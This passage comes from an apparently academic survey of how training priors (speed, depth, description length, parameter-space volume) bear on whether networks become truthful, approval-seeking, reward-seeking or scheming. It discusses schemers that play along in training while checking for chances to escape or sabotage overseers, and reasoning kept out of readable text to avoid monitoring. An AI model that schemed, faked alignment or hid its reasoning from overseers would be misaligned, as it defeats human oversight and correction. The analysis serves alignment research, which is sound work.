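This only helps if the training questions are hard enough. If a modest amount of reasoning gives the human's answer to all of them, the simulator's running time is fixed after all. But questions can also be too hard. The simulator couldn't read an encrypted message in the video, but the predictor might not be able to either, which would leave the translator nothing to look up. The training set would need questions between these extremes. Switching to direct translation would also have to save more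 time than any other change to the simulator, such as a faster approximation of human reasoning. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out such a training set, and they considered this idea more promising than their earlier ones.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers penalizing the reporter for how much of the predictor's computation it needs. Suppose a robber hides the theft behind a fake screen, which later rips in view of the camera. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, while the human simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the rip will show. However, a reporter could save even more time by stopping once it can determine *either* that the diamond is safe *or* that the human will think so. If a skilled robber first tampers with the camera, this reporter can immediately determine that nobody will ever notice a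 theft, so it answers that the diamond is safe before the predictor has computed whether the robber takes it.

One can also compare the reporter's answers across many inputs. A human simulator handles each input separately, so it might describe tampering in one scene but not in a nearly identical one where the tampering is harder to see. To look consistent, it would have to process other inputs it might face, which takes time. Christiano and colleagues suspect that there is usually a way to look consistent that takes little computation, but they say their argument for this is far from conclusive. The computation-time argument therefore remains unsettled, and it depends at least as much on the training questions as on the prior.

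### Lookup tables

A strong enough penalty on time favours a lookup table, which stores the training questions with their answers and does no reasoning. A table has no goal, so at this extreme the prior no longer favours any one of truth, approval and reward as the model's goal. The expected model is useless on new questions.

Milder penalties can cause similar failures. Suppose a network is trained to sort lists of at most ten items. A short program would use a loop that works for any length, while a faster one might use a fixed set of comparisons that fails on longer lists. Colognese suggests also testing candidates on other kinds of input and rejecting those that fail. A reader replied that most of the remaining candidates would be the same tables with just enough extra entries to pass.

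A depth penalty hardly affects a large lookup table, but a size penalty might rule it out. Suppose the table stores a million training questions of 1,000 bits each. A circuit can compare a new question with every stored question at once, in one level of gates. It needs 10 more levels to combine the 1,000 comparisons for each stored question, and another 20 to combine the results for all million questions. The circuit is therefore only about 31 levels deep, but it has roughly a billion gates.

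A depth prior still prefers a real computation to an arbitrary table when the computation is shallower, because the table's depth grows with the logarithm of its number of entries. Returning the last bit of the input, for example, takes no gates. This does little to resolve the worry about tables, since most tasks worth training a large model for probably need more than a few dozen levels. Researchers who measure the depth of real networks have to exclude tables explicitly. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out that a table gives any function of *n* inputs a circuit of depth about *n*, with a size exponential in *n*. They therefore count only circuits whose size is at most polynomial in the network's number of parameters.

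The more practical reply is to combine a moderate penalty on time with one on length. Good players of the board game Go rely on learned rules of thumb, which are a step towards a lookup table and work far better than reasoning from the rules of the game when time is limited. But the penalty on length again counts against the direct translator, which needs extra bits. The time penalty has to be strong enough to make up for those bits but weak enough to avoid memorisation, and there is no guarantee that such a setting exists.

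### The reward-seeker and the schemer

For goals, the time comparison depends on how carefully the raters check. If the coding assistant's rater runs the code, an approval-seeker has to work out what the code will do, as a truthful model does, and then also predict the rater's reaction. The truthful model is faster, so a time penalty favours it. If the rater only skims the answer, the approval-seeker can predict whether it sounds right without working out what the code will do. This is probably quicker, in which case the penalty favours the approval-seeker. Superficial checking also produces more wrong ratings, which count directly against the truthful model.

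A reward-seeker does roughly the same work as an approval-seeker, plus a step or two to get from the rater's opinion to the recorded score. If automatic tests produce the score, the reward-seeker can skip the rater and predict the test results. Hubinger expects a model to be only slightly slower if it has to work out what its goal points to than if it stores the goal in full. A time penalty therefore does little to separate approval-seekers from reward-seekers.

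The schemer is slower than the reward-seeker in a more systematic way, because it has to reason about its own plan as well as find the behaviour that scores well. Carlsmith notes that, apart from this extra reasoning, it can act exactly like a reward-seeker until it has an opportunity to carry out its plan.

### Storing a goal or working it out again

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, an anonymous post from 2022, compares three programs that share a planner and a stock of knowledge. The honest program stores a goal that fits training and pursues it. The fast deceptive program stores that goal and a simple goal of its own, and switches to its own when a check shows that it has left training. The check could be whether anyone has factored a certain enormous number, since trainers can't fake the factors. The simple deceptive program stores only its own goal, so on every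 input it has to work out that it must pass training to reach the outside world, and then work out what training requires.

| Program | Description beyond the shared parts | Running time beyond the shared parts |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Training goal | Reading the goal |
| Fast deceptive | Training goal, own goal, check | Reading the goal, running the check |
| Simple deceptive | Own goal, a routine linking training to the outside world | Planning for the outside world, working out the training goal |

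The fast deceptive program is longer and slower than the honest one, if only slightly, so no mixture of the two penalties favours it. The simple deceptive program is slower but may be shorter. If it saves *B* bits and takes *S* extra steps, it beats the honest program when

*B* > λ*S*

The question is whether storing a fact adds more to the penalty than working it out again each time. (The post prints this inequality the other way round, apparently by mistake.) The author expects storage to add less, because a search has to consider several wrong candidates before it finds the right one. Chess programs loosely support this, because matching a few years of human improvements to their rules of thumb takes an exponential increase in computing power. The author calls this intuition vague.

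To make the time penalty strong enough, the post suggests giving a network very few rounds of computation per action at first, and adding rounds only until it performs well. A deceptive program ends up using the same strategy as the honest one, so the honest one can solve the task in any amount of time that is enough for the deceptive one. The deceptive program should therefore need more rounds, and training would stop before it had enough. This works only if each added round takes less time than the difference between the two programs' running times. Colognese raises the same concern about large jumps in computation.

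One commenter objected that a capable planner has to understand what people want anyway, so working out the training goal adds almost no computation. The author replied with the example of a chatbot that secretly wants paperclips. It has to realise that it can't make many paperclips now, that it may be able to later, and that it should please its overseers until then. It then has to work out how to treat the customer, which is where an honest chatbot starts. The example shows that there are extra steps, but not that there are many. Another commenter doubted that networks have a planner with replaceable goals, and the author agreed that the programs are oversimplified.

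A more serious limitation is that the comparison barely addresses approval-seeking. The "honest" program can pursue any goal that fits the training data, including pleasing the raters. A commenter described an AI trained to guard diamonds that learns its trainers judge it by camera, and fools the cameras when it can. The author agreed that the argument doesn't cover this case. A speed prior can therefore make schemers less likely without making approval-seekers any less likely.

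### Caching and searches inside the network

The conclusion "I should do well in training" is the same on every input, so a schemer could store it instead of deriving it each time. The time penalty would then apply only to the time needed to look it up. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior* accepts that its argument fails for a network whose memory persists between training episodes, because the network can deliberate at length once and reuse the result in thousands of episodes.

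Storing the conclusion has its own risks for a schemer. Carlsmith points out that the conclusion would take up parameters, like any other stored goal. Training might also strengthen the conclusion directly and discard the goal that led to it, leaving a model that only tries to do well in training. The answer to whether now is a good time to escape is harder to store, since it depends on the situation.

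Another objection is that a fast network might contain a search that doesn't itself favour speed. Christiano had conjectured that the fastest way to solve a problem never involves deception. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) argues against this, taking "fastest" to mean the circuit with the fewest gates:

1. Suppose that for some set of tasks, the smallest circuit works by machine learning. For each task it searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and then runs it.
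2. Suppose that on at least one of these tasks the search finds a deceptive policy.
3. Combine the tasks into one large task that starts by presenting any one of them. The smallest circuit for the large task is the same as the smallest circuit for the set.
4. On some input, that circuit runs a deceptive policy, even though it is the smallest circuit that solves the large task.

The quickest search usually finds policies that are easy to reach, which are likely to have short descriptions, rather than the policy that runs fastest. A penalty on computation can therefore produce a network whose inner search follows something like a description-length prior, with the advantages that such a prior gives the schemer.

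The proof shows only that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks is deceptive on one of them, then the smallest circuit for some single task is deceptive too. A commenter noticed that the proof would work equally well for any property other than deception, and that it never uses the assumption about search. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumptions in the first two steps.

Another commenter doubted the first assumption, because the smallest circuit could contain the results of the search without the search itself. Hubinger replied that this works for a few tasks but not for many. For example, a circuit that has to find the minimum of any convex function would need an enormous table of answers, whereas a learning procedure takes about the same time for each new function. The commenter agreed about tables but still expected good direct rules to beat learning. The objection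 matters most for networks that have to learn new skills while they run. Hubinger leaves open the problem of finding a penalty that would also make the inner search prefer small circuits.

### How much time scheming takes

Carlsmith divides the schemer's extra reasoning into deciding to play along, checking for a chance to escape or take power, and, optionally, sabotaging its overseers in the meantime. He thinks the decision is probably easy for a capable model. Checking is harder if people are watching closely and setting traps, which he compares to planning a theft in a surveillance state where the police constantly tempt people to steal. A schemer that checks too little may miss its chance, but checking too much leaves less capacity for its task and lowers its score. Sabotage is harder still, because the schemer has to hide what it did and keep its story consistent.

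Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs at most 10,000 steps in sequence. If the decision to play along takes ten steps, it uses 0.1% of the computation. By his more generous estimate, a simpler goal saves a millionth of the parameters, or 0.0001%. He concludes that the extra time probably matters more than the saved parameters, but calls the calculation "initial and hazy".

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. Ten of Carlsmith's steps amount to about one layer. If each step of reasoning needed a whole layer, the reasoning would take 1% of the computation, and if it ran in parallel with the task, it might add close to nothing. Comparing the percentages also assumes that a given share of computation matters about as much as the same share of parameters, and Carlsmith invites others to work out the real exchange rate between the two. Under Levin's prior, ten extra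 steps in 10,000 add about 0.0014 bits to the penalty, so a goal that was even one bit shorter would outweigh them.

Carlsmith also warns that both effects could be too small to matter. A training process that stops early, or gives the model plenty of compute, may not be sensitive to a difference of 0.1%. The same concern applies to most speed arguments about goals, since the extra steps involved are few compared with those the task requires.

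### Depth as a limit in transformers

An ordinary transformer runs through all its layers for every token (word or piece of a word) it produces. Leaving a layer idle saves no computation, so the number of layers limits how much reasoning the model can do, but using more of them carries no penalty. A schemer can therefore do its extra reasoning in spare layers without being penalized. The extra reasoning makes its answers worse only on inputs where the task needs every layer.

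Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured the limit for the Gemma 3 models. They break a network down into simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and count the longest chain in which each operation depends on the one before. Adding four numbers, for example, takes a chain of two additions, because two pairs can be added at the same time. In one pass, the longest chain is at most 4,490 operations for the smallest model and 11,662 for the largest. The larger figure is close to Carlsmith's 10,000 steps, but most of these operations are single pieces of arithmetic, and a step of reasoning presumably takes many of them.

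The limit restricts some kinds of reasoning more than others. Under widely believed conjectures, certain planning problems have no shallow circuits of reasonable size, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect a network to struggle to plan much in a single pass. A schemer would have much more trouble devising a complicated escape in one pass than recalling that it should behave well for now.

Written reasoning relaxes the limit. Each token the model writes becomes input for the next pass, so a model that writes 1,000 tokens can perform up to about 11.7 million operations in sequence. But any chain longer than a single pass has to go through the text, where people can read it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the term opaque serial depth for the longest chain that avoids readable text. It depends on the design of the network:

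- A standard transformer's opaque depth grows with its number of layers and only slowly with the length of the text.
- A recurrent network, which passes hidden information from each token to the next, has an opaque depth that grows in proportion to the length of the text.
- A network with a lasting memory that people can't read has no limit, because the memory can hold the results of any amount of earlier reasoning. This is the caching objection again, in terms of depth.

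Text diffusion models, which refine a whole block of text over several rounds, are harder to classify. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) estimates that one such model has an opaque depth of 23,571 if people can read the intermediate versions of the text, against 21,235 for a comparable Gemma 4 model. If people can't read them, the depth is multiplied by roughly the number of rounds, which is usually 12 to 16 but can reach 48.

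When a model reasons in writing, developers can also penalise time directly by subtracting a little reward for every token. The model then learns to use the shortest reasoning that works on each input. Hubinger mentions chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason in writing, as a possible source of such an average-case speed bias. Colognese describes two other ways to get one. A network could run repeatedly on its own output, with a penalty for each round, or it could have an exit after every layer, with a larger penalty for later exits. Either would penalise a schemer that deliberates at length. However, a penalty on tokens gives the model an incentive to move its deliberation out of the text and into its layers, where the penalty doesn't apply.

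A low opaque depth also doesn't guarantee that the text is readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a version of the measure that developers can calculate before training, from the network's design and the training plan. This version counts written reasoning as a break in the chain even if strong length penalties later make the writing illegible. It shows how much reasoning has to pass through the text, but someone still has to check whether people can follow that text.

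### Whether training favours fast or shallow solutions

Hubinger doubts that developers will want a strong speed bias, because he expects it to make models generalise worse. His main evidence is double descent. As researchers enlarge a network, its error on new data often falls, then rises, then falls again. The error tends to peak near the size at which the network first fits its training data perfectly. Hubinger shows such a curve for language models trained to translate. The smallest model that fits the data has about the worst error on new sentences, so choosing the model that fits with the least computation would give one of the worst. He suggests this happens because real-world data mostly follows patterns that have short descriptions but can be slow to compute.

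This is weaker evidence against penalties on depth. The models in the experiment differ in width (the size of their internal representations), and a wider network does more work in total but takes about the same number of steps in sequence. The number of parameters also measures description length at least as well as it measures time, so on a crude reading the curve would count against choosing the simplest network too. Hubinger answers that a network with few parameters doesn't necessarily compute a simple function. He predicts that the peak would disappear if larger models were added in order of the simplicity of the functions they compute, which an experiment could test.

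A network of fixed depth may also be biased toward shallow computation. In a transformer, each block of layers adds its output to a running total, so information can also bypass the block. A network with 100 blocks therefore contains 2^100 paths, and a typical path goes through about 50 blocks. Some researchers conclude that such deep networks behave like ensembles of shallower ones, with most of the learning happening in the shorter paths. This description is only approximate, because each block's output depends on everything added before it.

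If it is roughly right, training puts a soft penalty on depth even though every forward pass takes the same time. Long chains of reasoning would be harder to learn, including a schemer's reasoning and the checking of each step in a long proof. A truthful model has to do that checking, but an approval-seeker can skip it if its raters respond mainly to a confident tone.

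## Measuring volume in parameter space

The random draw that sets a network's weights before training defines a prior over functions, without a theorist having to choose penalties on length, time and depth. Under this prior, a function's probability is its parameter-space volume, the share of draws that produce it. Because the prior is defined over the weights, which are what training adjusts, it may be a better guide to what training finds than a prior over programs. It is also much harder to calculate for anything as complicated as a goal.

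### A network with three weights

Researchers call the rule that assigns a function to each weight setting the parameter-function map. If θ is a weight setting and *f*_θ is the function it produces, the prior is

P(*f*) = the probability that *f*_θ = *f*, when θ comes from the initialisation distribution

The quantity −log₂ P(*f*) is then a prior penalty in bits, like the one for description length.

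Suppose a network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and three weights. It computes

output = *a* × max(0, *bx*₁ + *cx*₂)

Each weight is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, so there are 27 settings. The output is always zero in the nine settings where *a* is zero and in the eight where *a* is not zero but neither *b* nor *c* is positive. The remaining ten settings each produce a different function. "Always zero" therefore has a probability of 17/27, or 63%, and a penalty of 0.7 bits. Each of the other ten functions has a probability of 3.7% and a penalty of 4.8 bits.

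The constant function has so much volume because fixing one weight is enough to produce it, which leaves the other two free. More generally, if every weight can take two values and a function requires particular values for *k* of them, it fills 2^(−*k*) of the space. Its penalty is *k* bits, roughly the length of a description that gives only the values that matter. The penalty also depends on how precisely each weight must be set. A weight that has to lie within a particular thousandth of its range adds about 10 bits, while one that only has to be positive adds 1 bit if half its range is positive.

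This is why volume and description length often agree. But they differ slightly even in the example, because volume adds up every way of producing a function, while description length counts only the shortest. Setting *a* to zero gives the constant function a third of the space, which is a penalty of 1.6 bits. Including the second way of producing it lowers the penalty to 0.7 bits.

### How strongly random networks favour simple functions

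*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* measured this prior for a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. Seven such inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The experimenters sampled up to ten billion weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions appeared very often, whereas almost certainly none would have appeared twice if all had been equally likely. Extending the observed curve to functions too rare to observe gives probabilities that differ by up to 39 orders of magnitude. Sampling the weights from a different distribution made little difference.

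The frequent functions were simple ones, in line with an upper bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*a*K̃(*f*) + *b*)

Here K̃ is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, based on how much a standard compression method shortens the function's list of 128 outputs. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the network but not on the function. If *a* is 1, ten more bits of complexity lower the maximum probability by a factor of about a thousand. The bound implies that a function with a large volume must be simple, but it still allows a simple function to have a tiny volume.

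*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) tests whether this bias explains why networks perform well on new data by weakening it. The paper uses a type of network in which the bias depends on how widely the initial weights are spread. After training on 64 of the 128 inputs, about 2 × 10^19 functions still fit the data, and picking one at random does no better than guessing on the other 64. Networks with a narrow spread of initial weights did much better than chance when the target function was simple. Networks with a spread eight times as wide did considerably worse on the same targets, although the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more probable than the average function.

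This happens because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. With the narrow spread, the probability of each function falls fast enough with complexity to cancel this growth, so the network is about as likely to draw a simple function as a complex one. With the wide spread, it falls too slowly, so the network is more likely to draw a complex function because there are so many more of them. Similarly, each individual schemer could have less volume than the intended-value goal, while schemers as a family have more.

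### Whether SGD samples by volume

These results concern random draws, but developers train networks with SGD or one of its variants. Mingard and colleagues compared the two in 2020. For each comparison, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks, stopping each one as soon as it classified every training example correctly. They identified each network's function by the labels it gave to a test set. They then estimated how likely random draws were to produce each function, using an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. The estimated probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD mostly found functions from the tiny fraction with the highest probabilities. The tasks were all two-way classifications, such as whether a film review was positive.

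Later experiments gave conflicting results, which Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko tried to reconcile in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026). One team drew random weights until the network correctly classified every example in a training set of at most 32. These networks did worse on new data than networks trained by SGD. Another team used much larger training sets and found that most of the volume with low training error belonged to networks that did about as well as those trained by SGD, or better. Pakman and colleagues estimated volumes for small image classifiers whose weights could take only two values, with training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. The advantage of gradient-based training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew.

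Volume therefore seems to be a better guide to what SGD learns when data is plentiful. It is unclear whether this helps predict a model's goals, because language models train on enormous amounts of text but far fewer examples teach them what to aim for.

SGD also can't follow volume exactly, for theoretical reasons. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, point out that gradient descent moves fastest in directions where the loss is steep, so the weights bunch together in those directions more than they would if sampled by volume. Random noise in the training steps doesn't correct this, because it is also stronger in steep directions. They think volume may still predict which of several separate low-loss regions SGD reaches, even if it doesn't predict where in that region SGD stops. They also suggest that optimisers such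 as Adam, which rescale each weight's steps, may partly undo the advantage of simple functions.

SGD also has to reach a region before the region's volume can matter. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model long training runs as diffusion through a porous material, in which some routes are blocked or slow. Under reasonable training settings, the weights settle into a Bayesian distribution adjusted for which regions are accessible. If a model learns early to please its raters and no easy route leads away from that, a large volume of truthful networks elsewhere may have little effect on the goals it ends up with.

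### The volume around one trained network

Random draws will never produce a language model, so for large networks researchers measure the volume around a network that already exists. Scherlis and Belrose start from its trained weights, pick a random direction and move along it until the network's predictions differ noticeably from the original's. They repeat this in many directions and calculate the region's volume from the distances. Most of the distances are short, but a few very long ones contribute nearly all the volume, so a plain average usually underestimates it by millions of orders of magnitude. To reduce the error, they sample more often in directions where the network's behaviour changes slowly.

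Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the chance of drawing a network equivalent to Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, from the initialisation distribution is 1 in 10^360,000,000. That is a penalty of about 1.2 billion bits, or nearly 40 for each parameter. The estimate includes only weight settings that can be reached from the original in a straight line without passing through a dissimilar network, and Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how accurate their figures are.

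In another experiment, more relevant to goals, they trained two image classifiers to do well on the same training data, but gave one an extra incentive to do badly on a separate set of images. This "poisoned" network ended up with the smaller volume, even when they measured volume using ordinary training images, on which the two networks behaved alike. For much of training it had the larger volume, and it fell behind only after about 30,000 steps, when the two networks' performance on new images also began to diverge. Volume can therefore distinguish between networks that behave alike on the training data, although the experiment compared good generalisation with bad rather than one goal with another.

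The total penalty is so large that small differences are hard to detect. Christiano's illustrative gap of 9,000 bits between the human simulator and the direct translator would be less than one part in 100,000 of the penalty for this small model. An estimator could detect such a gap only if most of its errors were the same for both networks and cancelled out.

### The free energy formula

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how the volume near a solution affects Bayesian learning as data accumulates. Its central quantity is the free energy of a region of weights, which is the negative logarithm of the total weight that the prior and the data together give to the region. Regions with lower free energy are more probable. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) gives Watanabe's formula for *n* training examples as

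*F* ≈ *nL* + λ log *n* − (*m* − 1) log log *n*

*L* is the average loss of the best weights in the region, so *nL* measures misfit. The volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the best is roughly proportional to ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. A larger λ makes this volume shrink faster as ε decreases. The number *m* makes a smaller correction.

Two examples with two weights, *a* and *b*, show what λ measures. If the loss is *a*² + *b*², both weights must be near zero, and the weights within tolerance form a disc. Making the tolerance 100 times smaller makes the disc's area 100 times smaller, so λ is 1. If the loss is just *a*², *b* can take any value, and the weights within tolerance form a strip. The same change makes the strip's area only 10 times smaller, so λ is 1/2. In an ordinary statistical model with *d* parameters, λ is *d*/2. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that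 each parameter then carries a penalty of half a log *n*. Neural networks have many redundant weights, so their λ is lower than *d*/2.

A better fit can outweigh a higher λ if there is enough data. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) studies a small network that must represent six features in two dimensions. One solution arranges five of them in a pentagon, with a loss of 0.0687 and a λ of 7. Another arranges all six in a hexagon, which lowers the loss to 0.0482 but fixes three more parameters and raises λ to 8.5. If we put these values in the formula and ignore the smaller terms, the pentagon is more probable up to about 450 examples, and the hexagon is more probable after that.

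If two goals fit the training data equally well, *nL* cancels and the difference is

*F*₁ − *F*₂ ≈ (λ₁ − λ₂) log *n*

Suppose pursuing the truth fixes two more independent directions in weight space than pursuing approval does, so its λ is higher by 1. After a million examples, the approval-seeker has an advantage of about 20 bits, or a million to one. This advantage grows with the amount of data, even though every example fits both goals, because each goal covers a region of weights and more data rules out settings that pursue it slightly wrongly. The region for pursuing the truth shrinks faster because it requires precision in more directions. If each goal were a single exact function, examples on which they agree could not change the odds.

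*Patterning* (2026) states the general rule that, among solutions with the same loss, λ determines which one Bayesian learning favours. According to *Math for AI safety*, whether gradient descent follows this rule is a central open question.

Estimates of λ can also depend on how one defines similar networks. In Scherlis and Belrose's measurements, volume shrank about as fast as if no weight were redundant, whereas studies of λ for training loss find a lot of redundancy. Scherlis and Belrose suspect the results differ because they measured changes in a network's predictions instead of its loss, or because their distribution over weights gives little probability to very large ones.

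### How volume relates to description length

Recent work makes the link to description length more exact. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, construct a code in which the length for describing a solution is

log (total volume / volume of the settings that behave almost identically)

They prove that, for data the network can model exactly, this code is about λ log *n* longer than the shortest possible code for the data. They also compressed Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, using methods such as storing each weight less precisely. Models with a higher estimated λ were generally harder to compress, and when compression meant storing weights less precisely, the relationship was nearly linear over much of training.

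*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) reaches a similar result by a different method. Suppose a sender and a receiver train identical networks on the same data as it arrives. The sender only has to transmit what the receiver's network fails to predict. The receiver ends up with the trained weights even though the sender never transmits them. The paper proves that the extra length of this message is an upper bound on the description length of the weights, measured against the distribution of weights that the training algorithm tends to produce.

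Both results define description length in terms of the network or its training, and neither shows that volume matches description length in English or Python. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) notes that any method of prediction amounts to a preference for simplicity in some description language. It concludes that it probably makes little sense to treat the volume prior as an approximation to "the" universal prior over programs.

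*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) studies networks that apply the same layers in a loop and can therefore run any program. For very complex functions, the smallest total weight size that computes the function is proportional to K/log K, where K is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Training that strongly penalises large weights would therefore come close to finding the shortest program, if it found the best possible solution. Drawing the weights independently at random does not give the same prior as penalising large weights. As the network grows without limit, either networks with small weights become vanishingly rare, or almost every draw gives a network that never outputs anything. Musat leaves open whether the first kind of draw could still produce a sensible prior over programs.

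Real networks also tend to learn low-frequency functions first, meaning functions whose output changes slowly as the input changes. The length of a function's English description does not reflect this bias. For example, the rule "answer yes if the number of ones is odd" takes only a few words to state, but changing any single digit of the input reverses the answer. Although the rule has a very short program, a standard network is unlikely to compute it when its parameters are chosen at random, and usually has difficulty learning it.

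For the coding assistant, this preference might favour approval over truth. A rater's first impression changes gradually with tone, length and layout, while changing one character can break working code. But a trained model's later layers don't work with raw text. If they already represent whether the code runs, an answer based on that representation varies with it as smoothly as an answer based on tone varies with tone. A preference for low frequencies in the original text is therefore weak evidence about a goal that training attaches to an advanced world model.

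### Which goal needs the most precise weights

Random weights almost never provide the world model that any useful assistant needs, so every goal has a tiny volume at random initialisation. Which goal has the largest volume depends on how many weights each one fixes in addition to those for the world model. Carlsmith's measure of parameter simplicity, the number of parameters an algorithm takes up, is closer to this count than program length is. Carlsmith notes that Mingard's results, if accurate, would bias training towards simplicity before reward has any effect, though he had not investigated them in depth.

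Measuring volume could make small savings in parameters more important. Carlsmith estimates that a schemer saves at most about 50 parameters, counting one bit for each. If each parameter had to be set to within a thousandth of its range, the saving would be about 500 bits. No one knows how precisely the weights that connect a concept to the network's behaviour have to be set, so the estimate could be wrong by a large factor in either direction.

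When raters check superficially, an approval-seeker probably tolerates more error than a model with the intended values. Many slightly different ideas of what sounds good would earn the same marks, and all of them count as approval-seeking. A model with the intended values has to follow the facts wherever they conflict with the rater's opinion, which rules out more settings. The difference is smaller with careful raters, because fewer ideas of what sounds good would earn the same marks.

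A reward-seeker needs an extra step to get from a grader's opinion to the score, which should reduce its volume somewhat unless most of its graders are automatic. Any extra machinery that a schemer needs also restricts more of the weights to particular values, but a schemer could have any of many goals, and the total volume for schemers includes all of them.

These are guesses about mechanisms that nobody has located in a trained model, and they depend on how strictly one defines each goal. "Usually tells the truth" covers far more weight settings than "tells the truth even when every rater disagrees", so a careless definition can reverse the ranking.

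### Volume around a pretrained checkpoint

Developers start from a pretrained checkpoint when they train an assistant's goals. The checkpoint is the saved weights of a network that has already learned to predict text. Further training usually moves these weights a comparatively short distance, so the relevant prior is closer to a distribution over small random changes to the checkpoint than to one over random initial weights. A goal with almost no volume at random initialisation could take up a sizeable share of this distribution, because the checkpoint already contains a world model.

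Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured such shares for skills. They define solution density as

δ(*m*) = the probability that the score of θ + ε is at least *m* higher than the score of θ

where θ is the checkpoint and ε is a small random change to every weight. In a family of models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, the density of improvements on reasoning tasks rose steadily with size. For large models, guessing was good enough to serve as a training method. Gan and Isola drew thousands of random changes, kept the best 50 and let them vote on each answer, which mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning that used the same amount of computation. Without pretraining, the same method achieved almost nothing.

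Some of the improvement was superficial. On school mathematics problems, a model with three billion parameters gained 19.0 percentage points by presenting answers in the format the automatic checker required, and 12.3 points by solving problems it had previously got wrong. If the same holds for goals, parameter changes that satisfy a grader may be more common near a checkpoint than changes that achieve what the grader is meant to measure.

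The shape of these regions also varies with the behaviour. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, trained 18 models to adopt nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language or persona. They did this by adding one set of numbers to each layer, the same for every input. Typically the model kept at least half of the trained behaviour when they scaled this shift to between 0.61 and 1.86 times its original size, or rotated it by up to 50 degrees. When they rotated it towards the shift for a competing trait, the limit fell to 26 degrees.

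Behaviours with wider regions were also easier to find by chance. Random changes to the weights strengthened the behaviour in 17% of the cases with the widest regions and in none of those with the narrowest. This supports the view that volume around a checkpoint affects what a search finds, at least when the search is random. However, seven of the nine behaviours were simple ones that the models could probably already produce if asked. The other two, a letter cipher and a lookup table, followed arbitrary rules that the models could learn only from the new training data. Pretraining data certainly includes text about truthful people and about flatterers, so either behaviour may require only a small change to the weights. If so, the relative width of their regions would matter more than how long a description each would need from scratch.

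### Measuring the volume of a goal

None of these studies measured the volume of approval-seeking networks against that of networks with the intended goal. Scherlis and Belrose mention detecting scheming only as a hope for later versions of their method. The existing techniques are enough to design a first attempt, though:

1. Choose a pretrained checkpoint and two sets of examples. In the first set, the truth, the rater's opinion and the recorded score all agree. In the second they conflict, because the rater has made a mistake or the model can edit its score.
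2. Make random changes to the checkpoint, keep the networks that do well on the first set, and see what they do on the second. If 400 networks pass, of which 300 side with the mistaken rater and 100 with the truth, approval has three times the volume, an advantage of 1.6 bits.
3. If random changes produce too few passing networks, train some for each goal by adding conflict examples with suitable labels. Then estimate the volume around each of them, using a random distribution centred on the checkpoint.
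4. Train many other copies of the checkpoint on the first set alone, with different random seeds, and count how many end up with each goal. This tests whether SGD follows the volumes.

The third step needs the most care. Similarity has to include behaviour on the conflict examples, or the region around an approval-seeker could contain truthful networks. The networks should also be trained for the same amount of time, since volume tends to shrink during training. But the method measures only the region around one network, and a goal may occupy many separate regions, just as the constant function in the three-weight example came about in two ways. Experimenters would need to train several networks for each goal and check whether their regions connect.

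The size of the random changes also matters. Very small changes leave the checkpoint's existing tendencies in place, and very large ones destroy its world model, so a ranking that held at only one size would be weak evidence. Schemers are a harder problem, because a schemer that recognises the conflict examples as a test will act as if it had whichever goal serves its plan, and the experiment will count its volume toward that goal.

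## Finding the prior hidden in a counting argument

A counting argument goes from "more candidates have this property" to "training will probably produce it". Many arguments for expecting schemers include one. A count gives no probabilities until someone decides how much weight each candidate gets, so every counting argument contains a prior, even if its author never states it. Three questions help to find it:

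1. What does the argument count? It might be goals, functions, programs, weight settings or whole classes of model.
2. How much weight does each item get?
3. Would the same count, with the same weights, predict failures that trained networks don't show?

For the network with three weights, counting functions and counting weight settings give very different probabilities. The network can compute eleven functions, and ten of them are not constant. If each function is equally likely, a random network will have a varying output 91% of the time. But only 10 of the 27 weight settings produce those ten functions, so a network with randomly drawn weights will have a varying output just 37% of the time.

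### Carlsmith's strict and hazy counts

*Scheming AIs* gives the usual form of the argument, which Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument. Suppose trainers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode. To score well, a model with the intended goal has to value collecting gold coins during the episode, a reward-seeker has to value reward, and a model with a slightly wrong goal has to value something closely correlated with collecting coins. A schemer can value paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, provided that a good score now helps it get them later. There are therefore more schemers than non-schemers among the models that score well, so other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer.

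The strict counting argument is more careful than the general worry that most possible goals are bad. Most arrangements of car parts are not a car, but factories build cars easily because they don't arrange the parts at random. Training doesn't pick models at random either, and the strict argument allows for this by counting only models that already score well.

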